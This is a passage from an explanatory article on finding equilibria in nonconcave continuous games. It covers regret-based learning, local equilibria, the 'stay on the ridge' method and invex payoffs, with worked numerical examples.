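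The players can learn such an equilibrium over T rounds. Each player keeps a probability for every modification on the list and raises the probabilities of those that would have given high payoffs. To choose a strategy, the player starts from any fixed strategy, applies randomly drawn modifications one after another, and picks one at random from the resulting chain of about √T strategies. Applying one more random modification to the chosen strategy would shift the chain by one place. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this changes the player's expected payoff by at most about 1/√T.

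With 1,000 modifications and a million rounds, a player's average gain from the best modification is below 0.03 with 99 per cent probability, whatever the shape of the payoffs or the number of weights. But this guarantee covers only the modifications on the list, and a large network has far more ways to deviate. Cai and colleagues extend the method to infinitely many smooth modifications, but for a strategy of ten numbers, halving the error then takes about 4,000 times as many rounds, and the computation in each round grows exponentially with the number of variables.

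Small deviations move a strategy by at most a distance δ. For several natural families of these deviations, simple methods work efficiently, and for one family ordinary gradient descent is enough. These methods work because a smooth payoff is almost linear over short distances. It differs from its tangent by at most δ²L/2, where L limits how fast the slope can change, and the equilibrium permits an error of about this size. Finding a single profile with the same local guarantee is PPAD-hard. The players avoid this difficulty because the equilibrium is a record of all the rounds they played, and no single round has to be stable.

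This local guarantee is weak, however. In the game (x − y)², L is 2, so the permitted error is δ². At (0, 0), the maximiser gains exactly δ² by moving a distance δ, so (0, 0) meets the guarantee. Cai and colleagues prove that if the permitted error must shrink faster than δ² as δ shrinks, and all small modifications are allowed, the problem is NP-hard even for one player.

### Following a ridge to a first-order point

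Another approach is to accept first-order points as the goal and look for a method that always reaches one. Daskalakis and three colleagues published such a method for two-player zero-sum games in 2023, called STON'R, short for "stay on the ridge". Kosohorská and colleagues showed in June 2026 that it works for any number of players, even when their payoffs aren't opposed, because its convergence proof uses only the slopes of the players' payoffs.

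The method starts at a corner of the strategy space and deals with one variable at a time. A variable is satisfied if the payoff of the player who controls it has zero slope in that variable, or if the variable is at an end of its permitted interval and the slope points outward. In one example, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1. Player 1 receives 2xy² − x² − y, and player 2 receives the negative of that amount. The slope of player 1's payoff in x is 2y² − 2x, and the slope of player 2's payoff in y is 1 − 4xy.

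From (−1, −1), the method raises x until player 1's slope is zero, which happens at (1, −1). It then raises y and adjusts x to keep player 1's slope at zero, following the curve x = y², the ridge in the method's name. At about (0.40, 0.63), player 2's slope is zero too, and the method stops. This first-order point is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though player 2's payoff is not concave in y when x is negative.

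With more variables, the path may reach the edge of the strategy space, or a variable that had met its condition may stop meeting it. The method then changes which slopes it holds at zero and sometimes returns to an earlier variable. Under technical conditions that make the direction unique at each point, the method always ends at a first-order point. Kosohorská and colleagues solved games with up to six players in milliseconds. They give no useful bound on the number of steps for large games, and the results from February and May imply that no such method can be fast in every case.

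The method also does not distinguish first-order points that are equilibria from those that are not. In the game whose equilibrium is the Cantor distribution, it finds a point that is not even a local Nash equilibrium. In the game (x − y)², it would stop immediately because its starting corner, (0, 0), is already a first-order point. Kosohorská and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a first step and then checking whether each player is playing a best response.

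### Payoffs with no false peaks

The remaining approach is to find games without concavity in which first-order points are still Nash equilibria. A function is invex if every stationary point, where all its slopes are zero, is a global minimum, and incave if every stationary point is a global maximum. For example, the payoff 1/(1 + x²) is not concave, but it is incave because its only stationary point is its peak at 0. The function x³ is not incave, because its stationary point at 0 is not a global maximum.

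There is an equivalent definition that resembles the tangent inequality for concave payoffs. A payoff u is incave if

u(y) ≤ u(x) + ∇u(x)·η(x, y)

for all x and y, where η can be any function that assigns a vector to each pair of strategies. For concave payoffs, η(x, y) = y − x works. If the gradient at x is zero, the inequality says that no y beats x, whichever η we use.

*On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization* (Thoma, Shen and He, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which the payoff is invex in the minimiser's strategy and incave in the maximiser's. If strategies are unbounded, the stationary points of such a game are exactly its Nash equilibria, so a method that reaches a stationary point has found an equilibrium. The paper also gives conditions under which the equilibria form a connected set. One condition is that best responses do not change too abruptly.

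These results assume that an equilibrium exists. Incavity does not guarantee that the sets of best responses are convex, which Kakutani's theorem requires. One of Thoma and colleagues' examples is the invex function (y² − 1)²/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its minima form two separate lines, y = 1 and y = −1, so the set of minima is not convex.

Limits on the strategies can also remove the guarantee. The payoff x² + z, for a player who chooses both x and z, has no stationary point, so it counts as incave. But if x must lie between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, then (0, 1) is a first-order point, because the slope in x is zero and z cannot rise further. It is not a maximum, since the payoff is 1 there and 2 at (1, 1).

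Thoma and colleagues mention control problems and some forms of reinforcement learning in which every stationary point of a single player's objective is known to be optimal. The GAN with four weights does not have this property. If cd = 1, the slopes of the generator's loss are zero at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1, but the loss is 0 at a = b = 1.
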